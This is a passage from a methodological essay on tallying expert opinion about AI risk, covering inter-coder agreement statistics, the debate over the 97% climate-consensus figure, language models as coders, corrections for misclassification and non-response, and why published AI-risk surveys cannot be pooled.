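Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, also raises the figure. If confusing "mixed" with either of the other categories counts as half a disagreement, kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.61. The unweighted figure is better for this scheme, because partial credit makes sense for an ordered scale of concern, and a mixed statement doesn't lie halfway between "worried" and "skeptical".

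### How much agreement is enough?

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists several guidelines for interpreting these scores, and the rating of a kappa of 0.54 depends on which one is used. Landis and Koch, whose guideline is the best known, call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Another guideline rates everything between 0.40 and 0.75 as "fair to good". Krippendorff, who devised alpha, originally wanted at least 0.8, allowed tentative conclusions from 0.667, and considered labels scoring below 0.667 unreliable, but later wrote that 0.8 was the absolute minimum and 0.9 would be better.

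The same review calls these boundaries arbitrary, with no theoretical foundation. Krippendorff also cautioned, as quoted in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used. That seems right. The coders in the worked example agree well enough to show that both worried and skeptical experts exist, but not well enough to support a claim that 40% of experts are worried, because one coder would have said 50%.

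James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any agreement score. With 100 statements, a kappa of 0.54 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.68. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests double-coding a random subset of at least 10% of the material. This is reasonable for thousands of statements, but 10% of a 100-statement tally is only ten statements, which would widen the interval to between about 0.1 and nearly 1. Every statement in a tally that small should be coded twice.

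Rare categories cause a different problem, because coders can agree on most statements and still get a low chance-corrected score. Suppose each coder marks 4 statements out of 100 as naming existential risk, about the same share as in the UCL survey, and only 2 of those statements are marked by both. The coders agree on 96% of the statements, mostly because neither marked 94 of them, but kappa is 0.48. Nakamura and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Their coders agreed on 90% of texts in a task about commercial issues and 72% in a task about gun control, yet alpha was slightly lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41). Studies should therefore report both percentage agreement and a chance-corrected score, along with the full table of coders' choices.

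### The 97% figure for climate papers

The best-documented precedent comes from climate science. In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) had 24 volunteers rate the abstracts of 11,944 papers published from 1991 to 2011. Twelve of the volunteers did 97.4% of the work. The volunteers saw only titles and abstracts, not author or journal names, and their instructions called for two people to rate each abstract independently on a seven-level scale.

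| Level | What the abstract says about human-caused warming | Abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Endorses it explicitly, with humans causing more than half | 64 |
| 2 | Endorses it explicitly, without a figure | 922 |
| 3 | Endorses it implicitly | 2,910 |
| 4 | Takes no position, or calls the cause uncertain | 7,970 |
| 5 | Rejects or minimizes it implicitly | 54 |
| 6 | Rejects or minimizes it explicitly, without a figure | 15 |
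| 7 | Rejects or minimizes it explicitly, with a figure | 9 |

At first, the two ratings differed for 33% of abstracts. The raters could then see each other's ratings, still anonymously, and either defend or change their own. This reduced disagreement to 16% of abstracts, and a third person settled those.

To get the 97%, the team merged levels 1–3 into 3,896 endorsements and levels 5–7 into 78 rejections. They also rechecked 1,000 of the abstracts at level 4 and found 5 that called the cause of warming uncertain, which they scaled up to 40 for the whole level. They left out the other 7,930 abstracts because these took no position:

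3,896 ÷ (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 97.1%

Endorsements made up 32.6% of all the abstracts and 97.1% of those that took a position. Both percentages are correct, but the claim that "97% of climate papers endorse human-caused warming" is wrong because it leaves out the condition that the abstract takes a position. Without the 5 uncertain abstracts, the team would have got 98.0% instead of 97.1%.

About three quarters of the endorsements were implicit. Critics, for example on Econlib, pointed out that only 64 abstracts explicitly called humans the main cause. Skeptical Science, the website that organized the volunteers, answered that very few abstracts gave any figure for the human share, and found that 87% of those that did (levels 1 and 7) endorsed the consensus. A tally of AI opinion with an "implicit" level would need great care because, for instance, writing a paper on how to control advanced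 AI doesn't commit a researcher to any probability of disaster.

Cook and colleagues also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work on the same scale. They emailed 8,547 people and got ratings of 2,142 papers from 1,189 authors. Among the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus, almost the same as the volunteers' result. But the authors saw positions in many more papers. Among the self-rated papers whose abstracts the volunteers had put under "no position", the authors rated 53.8% as endorsements.

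### Tol's criticism and the reply

The economist Richard Tol thought the consensus was real but that the study had failed to demonstrate it. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, estimated how many errors remained after the volunteers had settled their disagreements. If raters make mistakes at random, an initial disagreement rate of 33% implies that each rating had an 18.5% chance of being wrong. In about 0.6% of cases, both raters would have made the same mistake, and nobody would have noticed. If the people settling the other disputes also erred 18.5% of the time, the final error rate is

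0.6% + (33% × 18.5%) ≈ 6.7%

Tol then corrected the ratings on the assumption that errors at every level followed the same pattern, and the consensus fell to 91%.

The original team replied in Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*. They accepted the 6.7% error rate for the sake of argument but objected to the categories to which Tol had reassigned the misclassified abstracts. At that rate, about 534 of the 7,970 abstracts at level 4 were wrong. Tol's method turned 55% of these, more than 290 papers, into rejections. When the raters had settled disagreements over such abstracts, only 1.8% ended as rejections, which would be about 10 papers. With corrections based on this observed pattern, the consensus stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

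The reply is right about the 91%. Knowing how often coders make mistakes isn't enough to correct a total, because the effect depends on which categories they confuse. But the team's calculation assumes that the mistakes the raters missed resemble the ones they noticed, and they would have missed any mistake they all made.

Tol also compared the volunteers' ratings with the authors' own and found that 63% differed, with a kappa of only 0.10. The reply was that the volunteers had read abstracts while the authors rated whole papers, which explains much of the difference. The two sets of ratings still gave almost the same consensus figures, 97.1% and 97.2%, because most of the disagreement was between endorsing and taking no position, and these figures leave out papers with no position. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

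Tol's objection about subject matter is harder to dismiss. Most of the papers were about climate policy or the effects of climate change, and an expert on carbon taxes who assumes that humans cause warming hasn't tested that assumption. Among papers on methods and past climates, Tol put the consensus at roughly 93–94%. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) added that the team hadn't tested for systematic differences between raters. Tol had asked for data that would identify each rater's work, which the team withheld to protect the raters' anonymity. Anyone planning a tally could avoid this dispute by telling coders from the start that their ratings will appear under a code number.

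### Where the comparison with AI fails

The climate study shows how to organize double coding, but its 97% figure is a poor model for a statement about AI risk. The papers it covered deal with warming that has already happened, and other scientists can check their measurements. Statements about AI catastrophe are mostly forecasts. If 97% of experts made the same forecast, that would show what they expect, but it would be weaker evidence about the world than 97% agreement among studies based on measurements.

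Silence also means something different in AI research than in climate research. Cook and colleagues argue that climate papers often take no position because the cause of warming is settled and researchers write about open questions. That can't explain an AI researcher's silence about risk, since experts openly dispute how large the risk is.

The climate papers contained 50 endorsements for every rejection, so volunteer coders could have moved hundreds of papers between "endorses" and "no position" without much effect on the 97% consensus figure. Opinion about AI risk is far less one-sided, so a tally of it depends more on how coders classify the statements.

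### When coders agree and are wrong

High agreement shows that coders apply the rules in the same way, but the rules or the coders' shared assumptions may still be wrong. Suppose two coders both believe that anyone who signed the 2023 extinction statement expects extinction. They will agree perfectly by giving every signatory the same label, but some of the labels will be wrong. Recruiting coders who disagree about AI makes such mistakes easier to catch. The climate volunteers all accepted the consensus they were measuring, and Cook and colleagues acknowledged that this might have inclined them to see endorsements. Ratings by scientists of their own papers suggested that, if anything, the volunteers had counted too few endorsements.

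Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, made a similar check on opinions about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and vaccines, using survey answers from 1,129 people who had also shared their Twitter names. Two members of the team read each tweet and judged whether its author was for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. When both readers were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. But the readers identified almost none of the people whose survey answers put them in the neutral group.

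One reason was that a single tweet seldom shows both sides of someone's view. Some parents, for example, complained about teaching their children at home during lockdown but still supported the lockdown. The survey's neutral group was also broad. For vaccines, it included everyone who was "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely" to get one, so calling some of these people supporters or opponents was an understandable mistake. Even so, a tally of quotations could miss experts with mixed views in the same way.

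The strongest check on a label is to ask the speaker whether it is right. In *Facilitators and Barriers to Adopting Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, two coders agreed on 74% of interview comments and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. The researchers then showed each participant how they had categorized that person's comments, and five asked for minor corrections. A researcher tallying AI opinion could send each expert the quotation and its codes, and ask both "Is this what you meant at the time?" and "Is it still your view?" Without the second question, an expert who has changed their mind might correct a code that accurately described the old quotation.

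Speakers can also misjudge their own past statements. They may have forgotten the context or want to distance themselves from an embarrassing remark, so the researcher should keep the original code next to the reply. Many won't reply. Only 14% of the climate authors did, and some people on lists of AI experts are dead. If time is short, the researcher can write first to everyone whose statement the coders disagreed about and to a random sample of the others. The random sample is needed because it can reveal mistakes that both coders made.

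### Language models as coders

Large language models can now code thousands of statements cheaply, and on many tasks they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues coded 100 texts from each of the 14 studies and had 13 models code the same texts using the same written rules. On the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the human coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The tasks were yes-or-no. The human coders had no training or practice round, so a well-trained team might have done better than the models.

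Results for opinions are more varied. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. When the model replaced one of the students, it was at least as close to the consensus of the other three as that student had been in 150 of 160 comparisons. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labeled whether sentences about the war in Ukraine took a side. Their kappa was 0.77, and the model's kappa with each of them was 0.62 and 0.58.

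Models have the most trouble with the middle category, as the coders in the worked example did. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested models on texts that people had labeled as in favor, against or neutral. In 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6's label differed from the human one 655 times, but it confused support with opposition in only 35 of them. In the other 95%, one of the two labels was "neutral". For Claude Sonnet 5 the share was 86%. A cheaper model, Qwen3.8-Flash, confused support with opposition 462 times, so a researcher can't assume that every model is good enough. The team had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the results might have been better with it on.

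Several studies have found that models classify statements as opinions when people consider them neutral. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that the most common error was classifying neutral statements as arguments for or against something, and that GPT-5.2 was among the leading models most prone to it. *PolitiSky24* (2025) describes a model that classified neutral reporting as support because it contained positive wording. In a tally of opinions on AI risk, a model with this tendency might label a researcher "worried" for explaining someone else's argument about extinction.

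People can mistake hedging for neutrality. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the opinions in 200 answers written by other AI models. The two groups' median ratings were closely correlated (0.85), but one of the people seems to have chosen "neutral" whenever an answer was hedged. Correlation can also miss a consistent difference between coders. If a model rated every expert one step more worried than a person did, the correlation would be perfect even though every label differed.

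Some of the trouble comes from the instructions. Li, Ning and colleagues defined "neutral" to include texts that were unrelated to the subject, only reported information or were too ambiguous to classify, so their results don't show how well models recognize a mixed view. The instructions in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) are better because the model has to record separately whether the text discusses the issue at all. However, a text with strong arguments on both sides still gets the same code as one that mentions the issue and takes no side. For AI risk, it would be better for the model to code probability, severity, priority, policy and benefit separately and quote the words that support each code.

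Hedges are about as hard for models to classify as the mixed category was for the two coders in the worked example. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (Chen, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label 186,642 sentences from interviews and talks by 100 public figures as hedged, neutral or emphatic. GPT-5.5 then labeled a sample of 1,863 sentences, and the two models agreed on 72.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.53. They agreed more often on which sentences were positive and which were negative, with a kappa of 0.63. Chen has not yet published a comparison with human coders, so neither model's labels can be called correct.

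Disagreement between models is useful for finding difficult statements. Nakamura and colleagues compared models with one human coder at a time. On the tasks where people agreed most, the models matched that coder on an average of 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that people coded differently. A researcher with 5,000 quotations could therefore run several models and have people code the quotations on which the models disagree.

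Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, just as people can. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people which emotions they had expressed in their own social media posts, then had other people and five models guess. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, and their guesses were closer to the writers' own answers. But even the models' majority answer was often wrong, and kappa with the writers' answers ranged from about 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, for both people and models. Emotions may be harder to read than opinions about AI, but a researcher who looked only at how much the models agreed could not have told how often they were wrong. Researchers should therefore also check a random sample of the quotations on which all the models agree, and ask some of the speakers what they meant.

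## How sorting errors move the consensus figure

The percentage calculated from the coders' categories depends on how the researcher counts mixed statements and on which mistakes the coders made.

### Counting the mixed class

Suppose coders correctly sort 100 experts into 30 who are worried, 50 who are mixed and 20 who are skeptical.

| What happens to the 50 mixed experts | Calculation | Reported as worried |
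| --- | --- | --- |
| They stay in a separate group | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| The researcher drops them | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| 70% go to "worried", 30% to "skeptical" | (30 + 35) ÷ 100 | 65% |
| 30% go to "worried", 70% to "skeptical" | (30 + 15) ÷ 100 | 45% |

Nobody's opinion differs between the rows, but "most experts are worried" is true in two of them and false in the other two.

Dropping the mixed experts gives the same result as assuming that they split in the same proportions as everyone else. If 30 of 100 experts take one side, 20 take the other and 50 are mixed, dropping the mixed group leaves 30 of 50, or 60%. Splitting that group 60 to 40 gives 30 + (0.6 × 50) = 60 of 100, which is also 60%. But people who see both sides may well lean differently from people who don't, so a researcher who drops them should at least write "60% of the experts who took a side".

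The larger the mixed class, the more the result depends on how it is handled. If only 10 of the 100 experts were mixed and the rest still divided 60 to 40, 54 would be worried and 36 skeptical. The four methods would then give 54, 60, 61 and 57%, a range of 7 points instead of 35. In general, if *w* is the worried share and *m* the mixed share, reassigning the mixed experts can produce anything from *w* to *w* + *m*, and dropping them gives *w* ÷ (1 − *m*). The two-camp figures from the survey by Bao and colleagues varied so much because 69.7% of the scientists were ambivalent or ambiguous.

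### Correcting for a coder's mistakes

Coders also make mistakes, which are easiest to study with a yes-or-no label such as "worried" or "not worried". Two numbers describe a coder's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of worried statements that the coder labels "worried", and specificity is the share of the other statements that the coder labels "not worried". Measuring either one requires comparing the coder's labels with a standard, such as an adjudicated label or the speaker's own answer.

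Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction based on these two numbers in 1978, for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few steps. The statements labeled "worried" include the worried ones that the coder caught and the others that the coder mislabeled:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

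Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a coder with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80 labels 40% of statements "worried". The corrected share is

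(0.40 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 31%

Working forwards confirms this. Out of 1,000 statements, about 308 express worry, and the coder correctly labels 262 of them. The coder also mislabels 138 of the other 692 as worried, so 400 statements receive that label in total. The 138 false alarms outnumber the 46 missed statements mainly because more statements don't express worry than do.

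In a more worried field, the same coder would instead understate the share of worried experts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share is too high when the true share is below a certain point and too low when the true share is above it. For this coder the point is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.15), or 57%. If 80% of experts were worried, the coder would report 72%. A field with 31% worried and a field with 80% worried would therefore appear 32 points apart instead of 49.

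### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a coder who labels worried and unworried statements "worried" at the same rate. Such labels contain no information about the true share. The estimate becomes unreliable well before the divisor reaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the observed share. With a divisor of 0.65, an error of one percentage point becomes about 1.5 points, and with a divisor of 0.10 it becomes 10.

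The formula can also give impossible answers. The coder in the example labels 20% of unworried statements "worried", so an observed share far below 20% shouldn't occur. If it were 15%, the corrected share would be −8%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the error rates don't fit the data. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI system that checks the work of AI agents, includes a batch in which the checker flagged nothing although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, so the correction could only return zero or less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. This is reasonable when the result is only slightly negative, but it could hide a serious mismatch between the error rates and the data.

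Small validation samples cause similar problems. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one dataset from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

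Estimates of how common a rare opinion is are especially sensitive to specificity. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of answers had the existential risk code. If the coding had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected share would be 2.9%. With a specificity of 0.97, it would be 0.5%, because mislabeling 3 of every 100 other answers would produce most of the 3.4%. The team published neither rate, so these corrected shares are only illustrations.

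Sorting errors mislead most when their rates differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Suppose academics hedge more than company researchers, so a coder misses more of the academics' worry. If the researcher measures the coder's error rates only on statements by company researchers and uses them to correct the figures for both groups, the result will still understate worry among academics.

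| | Academics | Company researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True share worried | 45% | 35% |
| Coder's sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Coder's specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Observed share | 32% | 43% |
| Share after correcting with 0.85 and 0.80 | 18% | 35% |

The academics are more worried, but the raw labels make them look 11 points less worried, and the correction widens this false gap to 17 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar reversal in real data, when one AI model graded the exam answers of two others. Using the same error rates for both graded models ranked the more accurate one lower, with high apparent confidence.

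Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 across the groups before applying the same error rates to them, but warns that a match isn't sufficient. The values in the table are close (0.60 and 0.65), but researchers should still compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

How hard a statement is to classify can matter as much as who made it. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, found that human reviewers raised false alarms on 58% of normal recordings in a test made up of hard cases. For clear recordings, the researchers assumed a rate of 5–10%. They corrected each pool of recordings separately, using a range of error rates for each. Researchers tallying expert opinion could do the same for plain and hedged statements.

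### Three categories

Random mistakes cancel out only if each category loses as many statements as it gains, which rarely happens when the categories differ in size. Suppose a coder correctly labels 80% of the statements in each of three categories and divides the mistakes evenly between the other two. These error rates give the following results for the 100 experts.

| | 30 worried | 50 mixed | 20 skeptical | Coded total |
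| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coded worried | 80% = 24 | 10% = 5 | 10% = 2 | 31 |
| Coded mixed | 10% = 3 | 80% = 40 | 10% = 2 | 45 |
| Coded skeptical | 10% = 3 | 10% = 5 | 80% = 16 | 24 |

The mixed category loses 10 experts and gains only 5. The coder also mislabels 10 of the 50 experts outside it, but half of those errors move experts between the worried and skeptical categories. The skeptical category loses 4 and gains 8. Random errors like these pull every category towards an equal share, which is 33% when there are three. The worried share hardly changes because it was already close to 33%, but a view held by 3% of experts would be recorded at 12%.

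Subtracting 10 from each coded total and dividing by 0.7 reverses the errors in this example, turning 31, 45 and 24 back into 30, 50 and 20. Real error rates are less regular, so a program solves three equations together, one for each coded total. The researcher needs enough hand-checked statements in every category to estimate all the error rates, and a random sample of 200 would include only about 40 skeptical ones.

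Coders who choose the middle category when in doubt distort the totals differently. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this habit rating 1,000 papers on a six-step scale. The judge put 312 papers in "weak accept" instead of the correct 250, and 40 in "strong reject" instead of 50. Correcting for the judge's error rates brought the averages to about 265 and 54, although the corrected figures varied more between simulations. The same habit in a tally of AI opinion would enlarge the mixed class, whereas the random errors in the table shrank it. As in the dispute over the 97% climate figure, the result depends on which categories the coders confuse.

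### Reporting a range

A researcher who doesn't want to decide what the mixed experts really think can publish bounds.

1. Count every mixed expert as not worried, which gives 30%.
2. Count every mixed expert as worried, which gives 80%.
3. Report that between 30% and 80% are worried.

Statisticians use this method for missing answers. *Interval Estimates of the US Immigrant Population* applies it to people who left a census question about citizenship blank, counting them all first as born in the US and then as foreign-born. In *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse*, Manski discusses such intervals, which need no assumptions about the missing answers, and a middle ground in which researchers make some assumptions, but weaker ones than usual.

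Rereading the statements can narrow the range. If 20 of the 50 mixed experts clearly call the risk large and 10 clearly call it small, the lower bound rises to 50% and the upper bound falls to 70%. The remaining 20-point gap comes from the 20 experts whose statements are still unclear.

However, an expert with mixed views may not belong in either camp, whereas someone who left the citizenship question blank still has a true answer to it. For such experts, the bounds only show which figures could result from sorting everyone into two camps.

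Bounds are also useful when the coders' error rates are unknown. Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010), in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, derive bounds from the agreement between repeated codings. Suppose two equally accurate coders each label 40% of statements "worried", with a kappa of 0.375. If they do better than chance and their mistakes are independent, these figures are consistent with a true share anywhere from 20% to 64%. At the lower end, both coders catch every worried statement but also label many others "worried". At the upper end, they label no other statements "worried" but miss more than a third of the worried ones.

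### Correcting from a hand-checked sample

If a machine has labeled a large collection of statements, another option is to have people check a random sample and use the results to correct the total. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of this method.

1. A model labels all the statements. Suppose it labels 4,000 out of 10,000 "worried", or 40%.
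2. The researcher draws 200 of them at random, and people label these without seeing the model's answers.
3. The researcher compares the two sets of labels. Suppose people label 62 of the 200 "worried" and the model labels 81, so the model's share is 9.5 points too high.
4. Subtracting this error from the model's total gives 40 − 9.5, or 30.5%.
5. The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the model's total with the much larger uncertainty in the 9.5 points, which come from only 200 statements.

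Suppose the model's 81 includes 28 false alarms, and that it missed 9 worried statements. The same data then give four estimates.

| Method | Share worried | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 40.0% | ±1.0 points |
| The 200 hand labels alone | 31.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 30.2% | ±8.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30.5% | ±5.9 points |

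The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin and is the only one that is badly wrong. Prediction-powered inference improves only slightly on the hand labels because this model makes so many mistakes. If the model had raised 4 false alarms and missed 2 statements, the margin would be about ±2.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) reports that the method can do worse than hand labels alone when the model is poor enough, and introduces a version that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less accurate.

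The Rogan-Gladen correction has the widest margin in the table, but Lee and colleagues point out that it can work when the hand-checked statements come from a different collection. If a researcher had checked the model on an older tally, where far more experts were worried, the model's sensitivity and specificity might still apply, but the average error of 9.5 points would not, because it depends on how many of the statements express worry.

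*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers check some kinds of statement more often than others.

1. Before any checking, the researcher gives each statement a known chance of selection, which can't be zero. Hedged statements might get 1 in 5 and plain ones 1 in 20.
2. People label the statements that the draw selects.
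3. A program learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other information, such as the date or the speaker's employer. It works in rounds, so it never predicts a label it has already seen.
4. Every statement gets its predicted value. For a hand-checked statement, the program divides the difference between the human label and the prediction by the chance of selection, and adds the result.
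5. The average of these values is the corrected share.

For example, suppose the program gives a hedged statement a 0.6 probability of expressing worry, and a person labels it "worried", which counts as 1. The difference is 0.4. Dividing it by the 1-in-5 chance of being checked gives 2, and adding that to the original 0.6 gives a final value of 2.6. This makes no sense as a label for one statement, but the average comes out right because each checked statement also represents similar ones that nobody checked.

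Egami and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts that a model had labeled as misinformation or not. The model was right 77.6% of the time, and the share of misinformation calculated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points on average. When 100 hand labels were used to correct the estimates, they were right on average, and their typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for estimates from the hand labels alone.

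Other tests suggest how many hand labels researchers need. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in analyses of how a label relates to other variables, and found both unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than the hand labels alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that 100 human labels were better than 100,000 machine labels at preventing false findings. Most tallies of AI experts contain at most a few hundred statements, so it is simpler to have people code them all. The corrections are more useful for collections of thousands.

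The checked statements must be a random sample. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, warn that a convenience sample invalidates both the correction and its margin of error. Checking only statements by the best-known experts, or only the quotations that are easiest to read, would show how the model performs only on those statements.

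All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for hedged statements. Chew and Williams (2026) address this in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* by adding a second round of review. Ordinary coders label the random sample, and an adjudicator reviews a random subset of it, which can include a larger share of the statements the coders disagreed about but must include some they agreed on. The adjudicator's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. Chew and Williams define the true label of a subjective text as the one the adjudication rules would produce, so if those rules misclassify hedged statements, the corrected figure will reflect that error.

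### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Sampling error comes from the chance selection of experts, and a larger random sample reduces it. A classification error repeats with every new statement, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. For the example coder who reports 40% when the true share is 31%, the usual margins would be as follows:

| Statements coded | Reported range | Includes 31%? |
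| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30–50% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 37–43% | No |
| 10,000 | 39–41% | No |

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues use the phrase "precisely inaccurate" for this problem. A tally can have classification errors even when it has no sampling error. For example, someone who coded all 76 comments on *Pacing the Frontier* could still misread some of them.

Non-response is a separate problem, and a bigger survey with the same response rate won't fix it. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) criticize election polls for measuring only the sampling margin, and propose a total margin that also covers non-response. Without assumptions about how non-respondents would have answered, the uncertainty can be enormous. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of those contacted took part, and 58% of respondents gave an extremely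 bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondents would have done so, to 94%, if all of them would have.

Researchers can adjust for both non-response and classification error in the same study. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants (8%) had refused the test. Edwards and colleagues first gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused, which raised the observed share from 5.3% to 5.4%. They then corrected for the test's mistakes, which lowered it to 2.5%. Classification error affected the result far more than non-response did, but few participants had refused. In a survey that 85% of the invited AI researchers don't answer, non-response could easily be the larger problem.

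## Comparing surveys and checking a published consensus claim

Each survey of AI experts reaches only part of the field, and averaging several surveys can be misleading. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the AI safety leaders attending it, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their mean probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 34%. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 about a similar outcome within 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. The simple average of the two means is 24%, and the average weighted by the number of respondents (59 and 655) is 16%, but neither figure describes the opinion of any real group of experts.

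The safety leaders already worked on existential risk, so most had presumably decided that it was serious. Their question also covered every cause of extinction, whereas the researchers' question covered only AI. One safety leader thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and had mostly nuclear war and similar dangers in mind. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. Some didn't count it as disempowerment if AI held power but human values still shaped events, though others probably did.

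### What recent studies asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing other people's. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI that does AI research. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, summarizes a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also a think tank, covers people who work on US national security.

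| Study | Who answered | Outcome, date and condition | Form of answer | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization; within five years; no new measures against AI risks | Probabilities for five levels of severity | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
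| Field and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 25 AI researchers | Risks from automating AI research; no date | Interview, coded afterwards | 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | 350 foreign policy experts | How the world will govern AI in 2035 | Share expecting each outcome | Over 80% expected fragmented governance |
| Survey of safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause; before 2100 | One probability | Median of 25% |
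| IST, April–July 2026 | 111 national security practitioners | An AI catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths; by 2050 | Probability, compared with the respondent's own limit | 61% at or above their limit |

Only the Delphi study and the survey of safety leaders have a probability as their main result. The other three main results are shares of people, and none is the share who think an existential catastrophe is likely.

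### Why the results can't be pooled

The outcomes range from a large financial loss to the end of humanity. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, so an AI accident could meet the Delphi study's financial threshold for "catastrophic" without coming close to an existential catastrophe. The Delphi team recognizes that its thresholds may not be equivalent. It also counts irreversible authoritarian rule as catastrophic, but suggests that this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The published examples also leave a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion.

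An outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Human extinction would involve more than a million deaths, so it would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. An expert who gives that catastrophe a 10% chance within five years can't consistently give extinction more than 10% in the same period. But the expert could give extinction almost any lower probability, and the limit doesn't apply after 2030.

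As with Christiano's one-year figure, converting an estimate from one period to another doesn't solve the problem. The panel's highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If that risk repeated in every five-year period until 2100, the total risk would be 97% (1 − 0.785¹⁵), a figure that nobody on the panel gave.

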